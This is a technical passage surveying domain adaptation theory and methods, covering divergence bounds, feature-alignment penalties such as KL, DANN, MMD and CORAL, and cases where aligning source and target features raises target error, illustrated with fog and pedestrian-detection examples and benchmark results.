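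Sufficiency can fail in a way that is hard to detect from source data. In the earlier haze example, the shift is pure covariate shift as long as the detector records the haze, and no ratio exceeds 9. The table shows the effect, in nats, of an encoder that discards the haze.

| Features | Marginal part | Conditional part | Joint divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue and haze | 1.7578 | 0 | 1.7578 |
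| Cue only | 0.0116 | 0.0476 | 0.0592 |

The joint divergence falls by 97%, and the bound falls with it. But its conditional part rises from zero, and the target loss of a source-trained model rises from 0.41 to 0.46. In the source, discarding the haze removes only 3% of the information about the label and raises the loss from 0.270 to 0.277, a difference an engineer could easily mistake for noise. Discarding it matters much more in the target, where haze is nine times as common.

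Nguyen and colleagues regard sufficiency as something that training brings about, because minimising the source loss pushes the encoder to keep information about the label. Wang and Mao object that cross-entropy training may not secure it. They split the expected loss on a training example into three terms:

loss = H(y|z) + average of KL[p(y|z)|p̂(y|z)] − I(W; y|z)

H(y|z) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known, and sufficiency requires it to be as small as possible. The last term is the information about the training labels that the classifier's weights W memorise. A large network can lower its training loss by memorising labels while H(y|z) stays high, so a low training loss is not evidence of sufficiency. A low loss on held-out source data is better evidence, although the haze example shows that it can still miss what matters in the target.

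Wang and Mao's remedy trains a second classifier only on predicted labels and penalises the distance between its weights and those of the main classifier. They tested it on handwritten digits, with upright digits as the source and digits rotated by 15 to 75 degrees as the targets. Average accuracy was 86.4% with Nguyen and colleagues' method, 89.6% with the second classifier and 91.2% with the gradient penalty. The comparison favours the two new methods because Wang and Mao selected their models with labelled target data, but took the 86.4% from Nguyen and colleagues, who had used source data for validation. Neither new method's accuracy measures whether the features became more nearly sufficient.

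Jiao and colleagues' weighting in a learned space also relies on sufficiency. They give an alternative analysis that does not assume sufficiency but requires the fitted encoder to recover a suitable reference representation, which is also hard to verify.

### The Ben-David bound and the best joint error

An older bound handles the missing labels differently. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider binary classification and a fixed class of models H. For every model h in H, the error rates satisfy

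target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ*

Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The largest difference between these two fractions, over all pairs of models in H, is ½ d_HΔH. The best joint error λ* is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in H achieves.

The proof uses the model h* that achieves λ*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source by at most ½ d_HΔH, and their disagreement rate in the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Together, these inequalities show that the target error of h is at most its source error plus ½ d_HΔH plus λ*, where λ* is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

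A model that sees only a binary cue can report a pedestrian always, never, only when the cue fires, or only when it does not. Two of these four models can disagree exactly where the cue fires, which is in 26% of source regions and 18% of foggy ones, so ½ d_HΔH is 0.08. The model with the lowest combined error follows the cue. Its error is 0.10 on the source and 0.18 in fog, so λ* is 0.28. The bound for this model is 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.28 = 0.46, compared with its true error of 0.18 in fog. Wang and Mao's extension allows the KL bound to be used for error rates, and with M = 1 it gives 0.10 + 0.23 = 0.33.

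The older bound has a practical advantage, because d_HΔH is unaffected by differences between the domains that no model in H can detect. Ben-David and colleagues prove that unlabelled samples give a reliable estimate of it if H is not too complex, and they approximate such divergences by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. Without assumptions about the distributions, no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of the KL divergence. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by having the encoder output a Gaussian for each image, so that they can calculate its density. But the advantage of the older bound shrinks for a large network. If two networks in H agree on all clear images and disagree on all foggy ones, ½ d_HΔH is 1 and the bound is useless.

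Like the conditional part, λ* depends on target labels. When the target images show bad weather, λ* may be moderate for networks that work directly on images, since one HRNet trained on both Cityscapes and ACDC did well on each. But λ* can change once an encoder has discarded information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that alignment can reduce the discrepancy while raising λ*, and Shui and colleagues prove a similar result for the conditional part of their bound. Under certain conditions, Nguyen and colleagues' second proposition guarantees that λ* does not rise above its input-space value.

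Wang and Mao also combine the two approaches. For losses that obey the triangle inequality, they replace ½ d_HΔH with a KL term for the inputs alone and keep λ*. In the fog example this gives 0.47, about the same as the original bound. Error rates obey the triangle inequality, but cross-entropy, the loss that most networks minimise, does not.

### Other divergences and newer bounds

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each domain with an equal mixture of the two, so it stays finite even when the domains don't overlap. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each comparison gives TV ≤ √(2·JS), which limits the increase in the fog example to 0.61. The constant in Shui and colleagues' published theorem is half as large, which is too small. When the domains don't overlap, the loss gap can reach M, but their bound is below M. The correct bound exceeds M in that case, so it is finite but not useful.

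A lack of overlap also makes the conditional part itself meaningless. At an image that the source never produces, p_S(y|x) can take any value without changing the source distribution. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, therefore compare labels at different inputs. They use optimal transport, which pairs source inputs with target inputs so that the average distance between partners is small. Their bound is

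L_T ≤ L_S + A · (transport cost between the inputs) + B · (average difference between the partners' label distributions)

B depends only on the loss, while A also depends on how sharply the model's output can change with its input. Both terms stay well defined for clear and foggy images. However, A can be very large for a deep network, and the distance between two images' pixel values may have little to do with how similar their contents are.

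Chen and Xia tested the bound on predictions of enzyme stability, training a small network on one enzyme family and applying it to 179 others. The calculated bounds followed the measured errors closely. But estimating the last term requires labels from both domains, so the method can explain a failure once target data are labelled but cannot predict one from unlabelled data.

Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use importance weights without assuming covariate shift. Their bounds separate the effect of conditional shift from the effects of softening the weights, a smaller effective sample size and errors in the estimated density ratio. Their robust training method also requires the target to lie within a chosen distance of two reference distributions, a condition they acknowledge nobody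 can verify from unlabelled target data. One version uses the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p − √q)², which stays finite even when the KL divergence is infinite. Their finite-sample guarantees still require overlap and a bounded density ratio.

Some recent work makes favorable assumptions about the labels. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) extends its guarantees to the target by assuming that p(z) and p(y|z) both match across domains, so the joint divergence is zero. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) allows the two domains to have different sets of classes and bounds the target error with a chi-square divergence between joint distributions, but its algorithm uses the model's own predictions as the target labels.

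*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives a lower bound on target error instead of an upper bound. It assumes a prior over possible tasks and defines U as the average uncertainty about target labels that remains after the learner has seen all the source data and target inputs. With k > 2 classes and U in bits, the error of any learner is at least (U − 1)/log₂(k − 1). If U were 2 bits for the 19 street classes, as much uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely classes, every method would mislabel at least 24% of the pixels on average.

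## Training an encoder to make source and target features match

Without target labels, training can reduce only two terms in the bound on target loss: the source loss and the marginal part of the KL divergence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore train an encoder and a classifier together to minimise

L_S + β · KL[p_T(z)|p_S(z)]

The first term keeps the features useful for predicting labels. The second term performs marginal alignment, since it reaches zero only when p(z) is the same in both domains. The engineer chooses β, the weight on alignment. In the bound, the divergence is under a square root, so its proper weight would depend on M and on the current size of the divergence. A constant β is simpler, but lowering the objective then does not always lower the bound. The objective also omits the conditional part of the divergence, which the second proposition limits only under conditions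 that clear and foggy images violate.

### One training step

For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every feature. Together they describe a Gaussian p(z|x) with independent features. One step of training then works as follows:

1. Draw a minibatch of B labelled source images and B unlabelled target images.
2. Run the encoder on all of them and draw one sample z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε per image, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Written this way, the sample lets gradients reach μ and σ.
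3. Classify the source samples and average −log p̂(y|z) to estimate the source loss.
4. Average the B source Gaussians to get a mixture p̂_S(z) that stands for p_S(z). Do the same with the target Gaussians to get p̂_T(z).
5. Average log p̂_T(z) − log p̂_S(z) over the B target samples to estimate the divergence.
6. Add β times this estimate to the source loss and update both networks along the gradient.

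Suppose a batch has two images from each domain, there is one feature, and every Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1. The source Gaussians are centred at 0 and 4, the target Gaussians are centred at 4 and 6, and the target samples are 4.5 and 6. At 4.5, the density is 0.24 under the target mixture and 0.18 under the source mixture, so the log ratio is 0.31. At 6, the densities are 0.23 and 0.027, so the log ratio is 2.13. The estimate is the average of the two log ratios, 1.22 nats. Most of it comes from the second target image, so a gradient step mainly reduces the distance between that image's feature and the nearest source feature.

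The estimate requires computing 2B² Gaussian densities and no extra network. For B = 256 that is about 131,000, which takes far less computation than running a large encoder on 512 images. To make a prediction, the model runs the encoder once per image and averages the classifier's predictions over several samples of z.

### Small batches and the choice of β

If p_S(z) and p_T(z) were known exactly, the average in step 5 would be an unbiased estimate. The mixtures make it too high for two reasons. A small batch often contains no source image whose Gaussian lies near a given z, and the logarithm magnifies such gaps, so log p̂_S(z) is too low on average. Each target sample's own Gaussian is always part of the target mixture, so log p̂_T(z) is too high on average.

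In an extreme case, suppose the two domains are identical, the means μ(x) follow a standard Gaussian and every σ(x) is 1. The true divergence is zero, but with B = 1 the estimate averages 1 nat per feature, or 16 nats for 16 features. The encoder can lower this false divergence by widening the Gaussians or moving the means together, which makes images harder to tell apart for no benefit.

The bias disappears as B grows. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on upright digits and tested on digits rotated by 45 degrees, accuracy was 93.4% with batches of 256 or 128, 93.3% with 64 and 89.5% with 32. Networks that label every pixel usually process only a few large images at a time. Each image supplies features at thousands of positions, but features from neighbouring positions are so similar that they add less information than features from separate images would.

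With β = 0, the objective is ordinary source-only training. With a very large β, the best encoder maps every image to the same Gaussian, so the source and target features match perfectly but contain no information about the label. In the pedestrian example, such a model has a source loss of 0.50, compared with 0.27 for one that uses the cue.

Even a moderate β can make the encoder discard useful information. In the haze example, discarding the haze raises the source loss only from 0.270 to 0.277 but lowers the marginal divergence from 1.758 to 0.012. With β = 0.3, the value used in the digit experiments, the objective is 0.80 for an encoder that keeps the haze and 0.28 for one that discards it. Training therefore favors discarding the haze, although this raises the target loss from 0.41 to 0.46. The same is true for any β above about 0.004.

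### The direction of the divergence

Suppose the clear source images show city streets and motorways, which form two separate peaks in feature space, while the foggy target images show only cities. Ideally, the encoder would map all the foggy images to the city peak. The order of the penalty's arguments determines whether it allows this.

KL[target|source] averages over target features, so it is large when target features fall where the source has few or none and the classifier has therefore had little training. KL[source|target] averages over source features, so it is large when source features fall where the target has few or none. The table gives both divergences for a source with 49.5% of its features in each of two peaks and 1% in the region between them.

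| Where the target features lie | KL[target∣source] | KL[source∣target] |
|---|---|---|
| All in the city peak | 0.70 | infinite |
| A third in each peak, a third between | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| All between the peaks | 4.61 | infinite |

KL[source|target] is lowest for the second arrangement, in which a third of the target images land where the classifier has seen almost no examples. KL[target|source] is lowest when all the foggy images sit on the city peak. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar example with photographs of buildings, and argue that methods that match both distributions in full might force the two source peaks to merge.

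The difference is one of degree. KL[target|source] is still 0.70 nats when foggy city images occupy only the city peak, so the encoder can lower the penalty by spreading them over both peaks or by merging the peaks. Only the source loss discourages merging.

In practice, Nguyen and colleagues also add a small multiple of KL[source|target], which they found speeds up alignment. They warn that a larger multiple can reduce accuracy.

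### Other penalties for mismatched features

Several older methods keep the same plan, source loss plus a penalty, but measure the mismatch differently. Ganin and colleagues, in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), add a second classifier that tries to tell from z which domain an image came from. If L_D is this domain classifier's cross-entropy loss, the method (DANN) solves

min over encoder and label classifier, max over domain classifier: L_S − λ · L_D

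Training adjusts the domain classifier to lower L_D and the encoder to raise it. A gradient reversal layer between them makes this possible in one ordinary backward pass. It passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. In a small test, Ganin and colleagues used two interlocking half-moons of points, with the target points rotated by 35 degrees. DANN classified every source and target point correctly, while an ordinary network of the same size made errors on the target.

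For an ideal domain classifier and equal numbers of images from each domain, L_D equals ln 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two feature distributions. The encoder therefore minimises that divergence, as long as the domain classifier stays close to ideal during training. In practice, the domain classifier may be too weak or too poorly trained to find a real difference, so its failure does not prove that the features match. A very good classifier is also a problem, because the encoder learns almost nothing from the images that differ most. If the classifier gives a clear image a 0.01% chance of being foggy, the gradient at its output is 0.0001, compared with 0.5 for an image it rates as equally likely to be clear or foggy.

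Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no opponent. It compares average similarities within and between the domains, using a kernel k:

MMD² = average k(z_S, z_S′) + average k(z_T, z_T′) − 2 · average k(z_S, z_T)

Kernel mean matching minimises the same distance by changing the weights of source examples, whereas here the encoder changes the features. For suitable kernels, MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. Computing it takes a number of kernel evaluations proportional to B². Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, use an estimate that takes two source and two target images at a time, so the number of evaluations grows only in proportion to B. They apply the penalty to the last three layers of an eight-layer network, because later layers depend more on the particular dataset. The main difficulty is choosing the kernel's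 width. With a narrow kernel, all distant points count as equally dissimilar, and with a wide one, small differences barely affect the result. Long and colleagues therefore combine kernels of several widths.

Correlation alignment (CORAL), which Sun and Saenko extended to deep networks in 2016, matches the covariance matrices C_S and C_T of the features. Up to a constant, its penalty is

Σ_ij (C_S,ij − C_T,ij)²

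This penalty is easy to compute but doesn't measure differences in the shape of the distributions. Suppose a feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in the source and follows a standard Gaussian in the target. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the penalty is zero, yet 38% of the target lies within 0.5 of zero, where the source has no data. The covariances are also hard to estimate from small batches. With 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has 4.2 million entries, and a batch of 32 images gives only a rough estimate of them.

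Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, replace DANN's domain classifier with a critic f to avoid its vanishing gradients. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it equals

max over f: average f(z_S) − average f(z_T)

where f may change by at most 1 per unit of distance. To keep f close to this limit, they penalise (‖∇f‖ − 1)² at source features, target features and random points on the lines between them. The critic takes several training steps for each step of the encoder, which makes training slower. The distance also depends on the scale of the features. An encoder that halves every feature halves the distance, but the domains remain just as easy to separate, and the classifier can undo the change by doubling its weights.

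The next table compares how strongly these penalties pull the domains together, measured by the rate at which each penalty falls as the gap between the domain means closes. It assumes a single Gaussian feature with standard deviation 1 in each domain and means 1, 5 or 10 apart. Each method multiplies its penalty by its own coefficient, so only comparisons along a row are meaningful.

| Penalty | Gap of 1 | Gap of 5 | Gap of 10 |
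|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| DANN, ideal domain classifier | 0.20 | 0.024 | 0.000002 |
| MMD², kernel width 1 | 0.33 | 0.030 | 0.0000002 |
| MMD², kernel width 10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CORAL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The features of clear and foggy images probably start far apart, where DANN and a narrow kernel give almost no gradient to bring them together. The KL penalty's gradient grows with the distance between the domains. This works because each image's Gaussian has nonzero density everywhere, so the features overlap even when the images do not. But that overlap comes from noise the encoder adds, so it does not supply the missing evidence about how pedestrians look in fog.

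Wang and Mao give another reason to prefer the KL divergence. If the KL divergence is small, the total variation must also be small, and so must the Wasserstein distance when all distinct points are treated as equally far apart. The converse is false, because the KL divergence can be infinite even when the total variation is tiny.

### Using predicted classes in the alignment

All of these penalties depend only on p(z), so an encoder can satisfy them while mapping target cars to where it maps source pedestrians. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tries to prevent this by giving the domain classifier information about the model's class prediction for each image. Its method, CDAN, multiplies every feature by every class probability. For example, features of (3, 1) and probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) give (2.7, 0.3, 0.9, 0.1).

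If the probabilities are all 0 or 1, the average of these products over a domain contains each class's average features multiplied by that class's share of the domain. The domain classifier can therefore detect when cars and pedestrians have swapped places. If it received the features and probabilities side by side, their averages would give only the overall mean of the features and the class proportions. Long and colleagues tried that simpler version without success.

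With 2,048 features and 12 classes, there are 24,576 products. When there are more than 4,096, CDAN saves space by replacing them with a random projection that approximately preserves their inner products. A variant called CDAN+E also gives each image a weight of 1 + exp(−H), where H is the entropy of its predicted probabilities. A completely certain prediction gets a weight of 2, and one spread evenly over 12 classes gets 1.08.

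With a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, CDAN+E reached 87.7% accuracy on Office-31, a set of office-object photographs in 31 classes. DANN reached 82.2%, an MMD method 80.4% and source-only training 76.1%. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes and more varied styles, CDAN+E reached 65.8%, DANN 57.6% and source-only training 46.1%. Long and colleagues suggest that class information helps more on Office-Home because ignoring classes hurts more when there are many.

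CDAN's weakness is that it relies on the predictions it is meant to improve. If the classifier confidently labels a pedestrian in fog as background, CDAN pulls that pedestrian's features towards the source background, and the entropy weight strengthens this pull.

### The digit and object experiments

Nguyen and colleagues compared their KL penalty with the four marginal-alignment methods and deliberately left out class-aware methods such as CDAN. Their results date from 2021 and 2022. One test transferred models from upright to rotated digits, and another transferred them between the digit collections MNIST, USPS (postal digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The largest dataset, VisDA17, has over 280,000 images in 12 classes, with images rendered from 3D models as the source and real photographs as the target. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the targets, and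 includes two later additions by Wang and Mao.

| Method | Rotated digits | Digit collections | VisDA17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 58.4 | 64.6 | 39.1 |
| CORAL | 58.7 | 80.2 | 39.5 |
| Wasserstein distance | 64.6 | 72.3 | 38.9 |
| DANN | 61.3 | 84.3 | 57.7 |
| MMD | 68.6 | 89.7 | 62.8 |
| KL[target∣source] only | 83.5 | 95.1 | 67.8 |
| KL in both directions | 86.4 | 96.0 | 70.6 |
| KL + second classifier | 89.6 | 96.5 | 71.3 |
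| KL + gradient penalty | 91.2 | 96.8 | 71.9 |

The KL method's advantage on rotated digits comes from the large rotations. At 15 degrees, source-only training reached 97.5% and the KL method 97.8%. At 75 degrees, the scores were 22.3% for source-only training, 32.1% for MMD and 68.1% for the KL method. Without a penalty, the Gaussian encoder scored slightly lower than an ordinary encoder on rotated digits and VisDA17, so it does not explain the gain.

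Nguyen and colleagues attribute their method's success to its stable training objective and the direction of the divergence. MMD's second place supports the first explanation, since it is also trained without an adversary. The evidence for the second is weaker because Nguyen and colleagues did not test KL[source|target] alone. Every rotated target also contains the same ten digits as the source, so the experiment does not reproduce the case where the target should occupy only some of the source's peaks.

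The comparison is also a limited test of the methods. The digit network had only four convolutional layers. In the VisDA17 experiments, which used a ResNet-50, the KL method trained on batches of 256 images and the other methods on batches of between 8 and 45. CDAN+E had already reached 70.0% on VisDA17 with a ResNet-50, almost the same as the KL method's 70.6%, although the training set-ups differed. On Office-31, the KL method scored 85.3%, below CDAN+E's 87.7%, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it was not the best method there.

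Alignment sometimes made results worse on PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes of object. The KL method had the highest average over the 12 transfers between these image types, at 69.1%, compared with 66.3% for MMD and 60.6% for source-only training. But on the transfer from sketches to photographs, the KL method scored 39.1% and source-only training scored 49.3%. All five alignment methods scored lower than source-only training on that transfer and on the one from sketches to cartoons.

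### The gradient penalty and the second classifier

Wang and Mao add a penalty λ₁‖g‖² to the training objective, where g is the gradient of the objective on the current minibatch. Their bound grows when gradients vary a lot between minibatches, which smaller gradients help limit. The penalty makes each step take more computation because training has to differentiate the gradient itself.

The size of the improvement depends on λ₁. For digits rotated by 60 degrees, accuracy was 75.5% without the penalty, 88.0% with λ₁ = 0.1, 82.8% with 0.3 and 80.1% with 0.5. The result at 0.1 had a standard deviation of 8.1 points over three runs, so the exact gain is uncertain. For the transfer from house numbers to handwritten digits, all four settings scored between 92.5% and 93.8%.

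The gradient penalty does not need target images. Adding it to source-only training raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.2% on rotated digits and from 64.6% to 77.5% on the digit collections, above the Wasserstein method's 72.3%. Better regularisation alone might therefore produce some of the gain that researchers attribute to alignment. However, Wang and Mao used target labels to select their models, which may account for part of the 13-point improvement.

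The second modification, the extra classifier, adds a penalty of λ₂‖W − W̃‖², where W and W̃ are the weights of the main and extra classifiers. It gained 3.2 points on rotated digits but less than 1 point on each of the other two tests.

Wang and Mao also varied the amount of unlabelled target data for the transfer from house numbers to handwritten digits. Accuracy rose until they used about half of the available target images, and adding more made little difference. During training, the sum of the two KL divergences between the feature distributions closely tracked the target error. This is encouraging for the KL objective, but the evidence comes from a single transfer where alignment worked well.

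### Comparison under common conditions

Papers that introduce a method usually tune it more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, avoided much of this problem by training ten adaptation algorithms with the same networks, training schedule and three penalty strengths. They used eleven shifts between sets of medical images, such as scans from different hospitals, and trained over 80,000 models. The algorithms included MMD, DANN and CDAN, but not the KL method.

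One task was to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with two phases of the same research programme as source and target. Source-only training reached 88.2%, MMD 88.0%, CDAN 89.9% and DANN 90.0%. AD2A, a method designed for brain scans, reached 92.1%, and training on labelled target scans reached 90.9%. Each test fold held only about 78 scans, so one scan could change the score by 1 to 2 points, and the differences between the general methods are too small to rank them. Source-only training was also within 3 points of training on target labels, which left little for adaptation to recover.

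The average algorithm beat source-only training on ten of the eleven shifts. The best model from any algorithm averaged 84.5%, against 87.5% for training on target labels. Alignment and related methods helped fairly consistently, though by much less than the digit experiments might suggest. For all of these scores, Xiong and colleagues used target labels to choose the best of many saved versions of each model, which is impossible when the target data have no labels.

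## When matching feature distributions raises target error

On two of the twelve PACS transfers, all five alignment methods scored below source-only training. Either poor tuning or alignment itself can cause such losses. Even if an encoder matches the source and target feature distributions exactly, a classifier that uses its features can be perfect on the source and wrong on every target example.

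### Matched features with reversed labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the input x is a single number. In the source, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and y = 1 if x is above −½. In the target, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and y = 1 if x is below 1½. The rule that y = 1 when x lies between −½ and 1½ labels both domains perfectly, so this is a covariate shift, but the source and target inputs do not overlap.

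Now let the encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. The feature z is then uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, so every measure of mismatch is zero. But y = 1 for z above ½ in the source and for z below ½ in the target. At each value of z, a classifier is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so

source error + target error = 1

On the matched features, lowering the classifier's source error raises its target error. The best joint error λ* rises from 0 on the inputs to 1 on the features. The Ben-David bound still holds, but it is now at least 1, so it doesn't constrain the target error.

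An encoder that maps target inputs to 2 − x instead of x − 1 would have worked. It matches the features just as well, and y = 1 for z above ½ in both domains. Both encoders bring the source loss and the alignment penalty to zero, so minimizing the training objective doesn't favor the right one. The equivalent mistake in fog would be to swap the features of pedestrians and lamp posts.

This is consistent with the second proposition about the KL bound, which limits the conditional part of the divergence, because that proposition does not apply here. The features are sufficient, since z determines the source label, but the ratio of target to source probability is infinite at every target input, as it plausibly is for foggy images.

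Even a little overlap changes the result. Suppose 1% of the source examples came from between 1 and 2, with correct labels. The ratio would never exceed 100. The first encoder would mix the two labels in proportions of 99 to 1 at every z, so no classifier using it could achieve a source loss below 0.056 nats, while the second encoder would still allow a loss of zero. A few labelled foggy images could show which encoder is better in the same way, although such a small difference in loss is easy to miss among other sources of error.

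### Matched features and different class proportions

In the reversed-label example, half of the examples have y = 1 in both domains. If the class proportions differ, an exact match forces errors whichever encoder produces it. The proof takes two lines. Matched features give the same rate r of positive predictions in both domains, and r can differ from the true share of positives by no more than the error rate:

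|p_S(y=1) − r| ≤ source error, and |r − p_T(y=1)| ≤ target error

source error + target error ≥ |p_S(y=1) − p_T(y=1)|

On the suburban road, where the share of pedestrians falls from 20% to 5%, the source and target errors sum to at least 15%. A detector that is perfect on the source would therefore get at least 15% of the suburban regions wrong, three times the error of a detector that never reports a pedestrian. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues prove the result for a source error of zero in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019). The inequality matters most for models with low source error. If the source error is 10%, the target error must be at least 5%.

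Pure label shift makes the conflict sharper. The encoder preserves label shift, so p(z|y) is the same in both domains and

p_S(z) − p_T(z) = [p_S(y=1) − p_T(y=1)] · [p(z|y=1) − p(z|y=0)]

If the left side is zero and the class proportions differ, the last bracket must be zero. The two classes then have identical feature distributions, so the features contain no information about the label. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) warns of the same collapse. In practice, the source loss penalizes this collapse, and training settles on a compromise between matching the features and keeping the source loss low.

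An encoder has more freedom when the domains also look different, because it can then treat target images differently from source images. Suppose the suburban images are hazy enough for the encoder to recognise, but the pedestrian cue keeps its usual error rates and fires in 14% of regions, compared with 26% in the source. The encoder could match the domains by making another 12% of suburban regions look as if the cue had fired. If it picked them at random from the regions where the cue had not fired, nearly all would be false alarms, and the target error would rise from 10% to 22%.

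Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that covers imperfect matches:

source error + target error ≥ ½ · (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

Here d_JS is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two domains, measured in bits, and the bound applies when the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. The proof moves from source labels to source predictions, then to target predictions, then to target labels. The first and last steps are each at most the square root of an error rate. The middle step is at most d_JS(features), because applying a classifier cannot increase the distance between two distributions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes and to CDAN, so adding class predictions to the alignment does not avoid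 the problem.

The general bound can be loose. When the features match exactly, it gives only 0.02 for the suburban road, while the counting argument gives 0.15. For the reversed-label example it gives zero, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because the class proportions are equal. The counting argument also applies when the features match imperfectly. The two rates of positive predictions can differ by at most the total variation (TV) between the feature distributions, so the errors on the suburban road sum to at least 0.15 − TV.

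Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four transfers between digit datasets with somewhat different class proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, but ordinary overfitting to the source data could produce a similar curve.

### Information the encoder discards

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, trace the problem to information the encoder discards. In their example, the input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and y = 1 if x₂ is positive. The coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. An encoder that keeps only x₂ matches the feature distributions and allows perfect predictions in both domains. An encoder that keeps only x₁ also matches them. In the source, y = 1 exactly when x₁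 is negative, so a classifier using x₁ can reach zero source error, but it is then wrong on every target example.

Their bound, which assumes covariate shift for the inputs, makes this loss explicit:

L_T ≤ weighted source loss + M · (lack of support) + η

The first term weights source examples by p_T(z)/p_S(z) wherever the source density is high enough. The second term grows when target features fall where the source has few. M is again the largest possible loss. The last term, η, is the extra target loss due to differences in p(y|z) between the domains. Only the first two terms can be estimated without target labels. In the reversed-label example, the first two terms are zero and η is 1 for the classifier that is perfect on the source.

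An invertible encoder discards no information, so its η is zero, but it also cannot make separate domains overlap. To make clear and foggy images overlap, an encoder has to discard some of the information that distinguishes them. This is harmless only if the discarded information matters equally for the label in both domains. Johansson and colleagues suggest also training the network to reconstruct its input from z, which limits how much it can discard. They conjecture that this keeps η small, but do not prove it.

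They also tested DANN on handwritten digits, with all ten digits in the source and fewer and fewer in the target. Every target image resembled images in the source, so source-only training should have worked well, but DANN's accuracy fell steadily as they removed digits. When they kept DANN's encoder and refitted only the final classifier using target labels, accuracy came close to that of a network trained entirely on target labels. The features therefore still contained most of the information needed to identify the digits, and the errors came mainly from the classifier fitted to the source.

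Alignment can still succeed without a guarantee. MNIST-M, a popular benchmark, lays the digits over colour photographs, so its images do not overlap with the plain digits. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results of over 55% accuracy from source-only training, over 80% with unlabelled target images and over 95% with target labels. A digit's strokes survive the change of background, so an encoder has reliable features to match. When Johansson and colleagues removed digits from MNIST-M too, DANN's advantage shrank until it did no better than source-only training.

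### Matching after reweighting the classes

If different class proportions make exact matching harmful, one repair is to correct the proportions first. Tachet des Combes and colleagues give each source example its label-shift weight w(y) and match the target features to the weighted source features:

p_T(z) = Σ_y w(y) p_S(z, y)

In the suburban road example, regions containing a pedestrian then make up 5% of the weighted source data, so matching feature distributions no longer forces the model to predict pedestrians at the wrong rate.

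The method is designed to achieve **generalised label shift**, where p(z|y) is the same in both domains. The images of a class may differ between domains as long as the distribution of their features does not. If this condition holds, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the highest error rate for any class in the source. The pedestrian cue is wrong for 10% of each class, so the limit is 0.20, which equals the sum of its source and target errors under label shift.

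Without target labels, training can match the overall distribution of weighted features but cannot directly match the distribution within each class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the overall distribution also matches the class distributions if each class has its own region of feature space that is the same in both domains. Checking this condition would require target labels. In the reversed-label example, the class proportions are equal, so every weight is 1 and the method makes the same mistake as unweighted matching.

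Training recalculates the weights with the confusion-matrix method after every pass through the data and averages them with their previous values. This is circular, since the estimate is right only if p(z|y) already matches across domains, which is the goal of training. There is no proof that the weights converge to the true ones, and in the experiments they came close but did not fully converge.

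Even so, the weights helped most when class proportions differed between domains, as the theory predicts. Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 digit-recognition tasks by removing classes from one domain or the other. Weighting improved DANN on all 100, by an average of 6.6 percentage points, and CDAN on 94, by an average of 2.3 points. On the original VisDA dataset, DANN scored 61.9% and source-only training scored 48.4%. When they removed 70% of the source images from half of the classes, DANN scored 52.9%, only 4 points above source-only training. Weighted DANN scored 60.2%, and a version that used the true weights scored 62.1%.

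A further experiment on digits tested two parts of the method separately. Using the true weights only in the domain classifier's loss raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while reweighting only the label classifier's loss raised it to 84.5%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from changing what the encoder had to match. Each score is the best test accuracy reached during training, so it depends on target labels.

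### Relaxed alignment and support alignment

Another approach asks for less than an exact match. In **relaxed alignment**, Wu and colleagues penalise the encoder only where the target density is too high relative to the source density. The penalty is zero if, for every z,

p_T(z)/p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β

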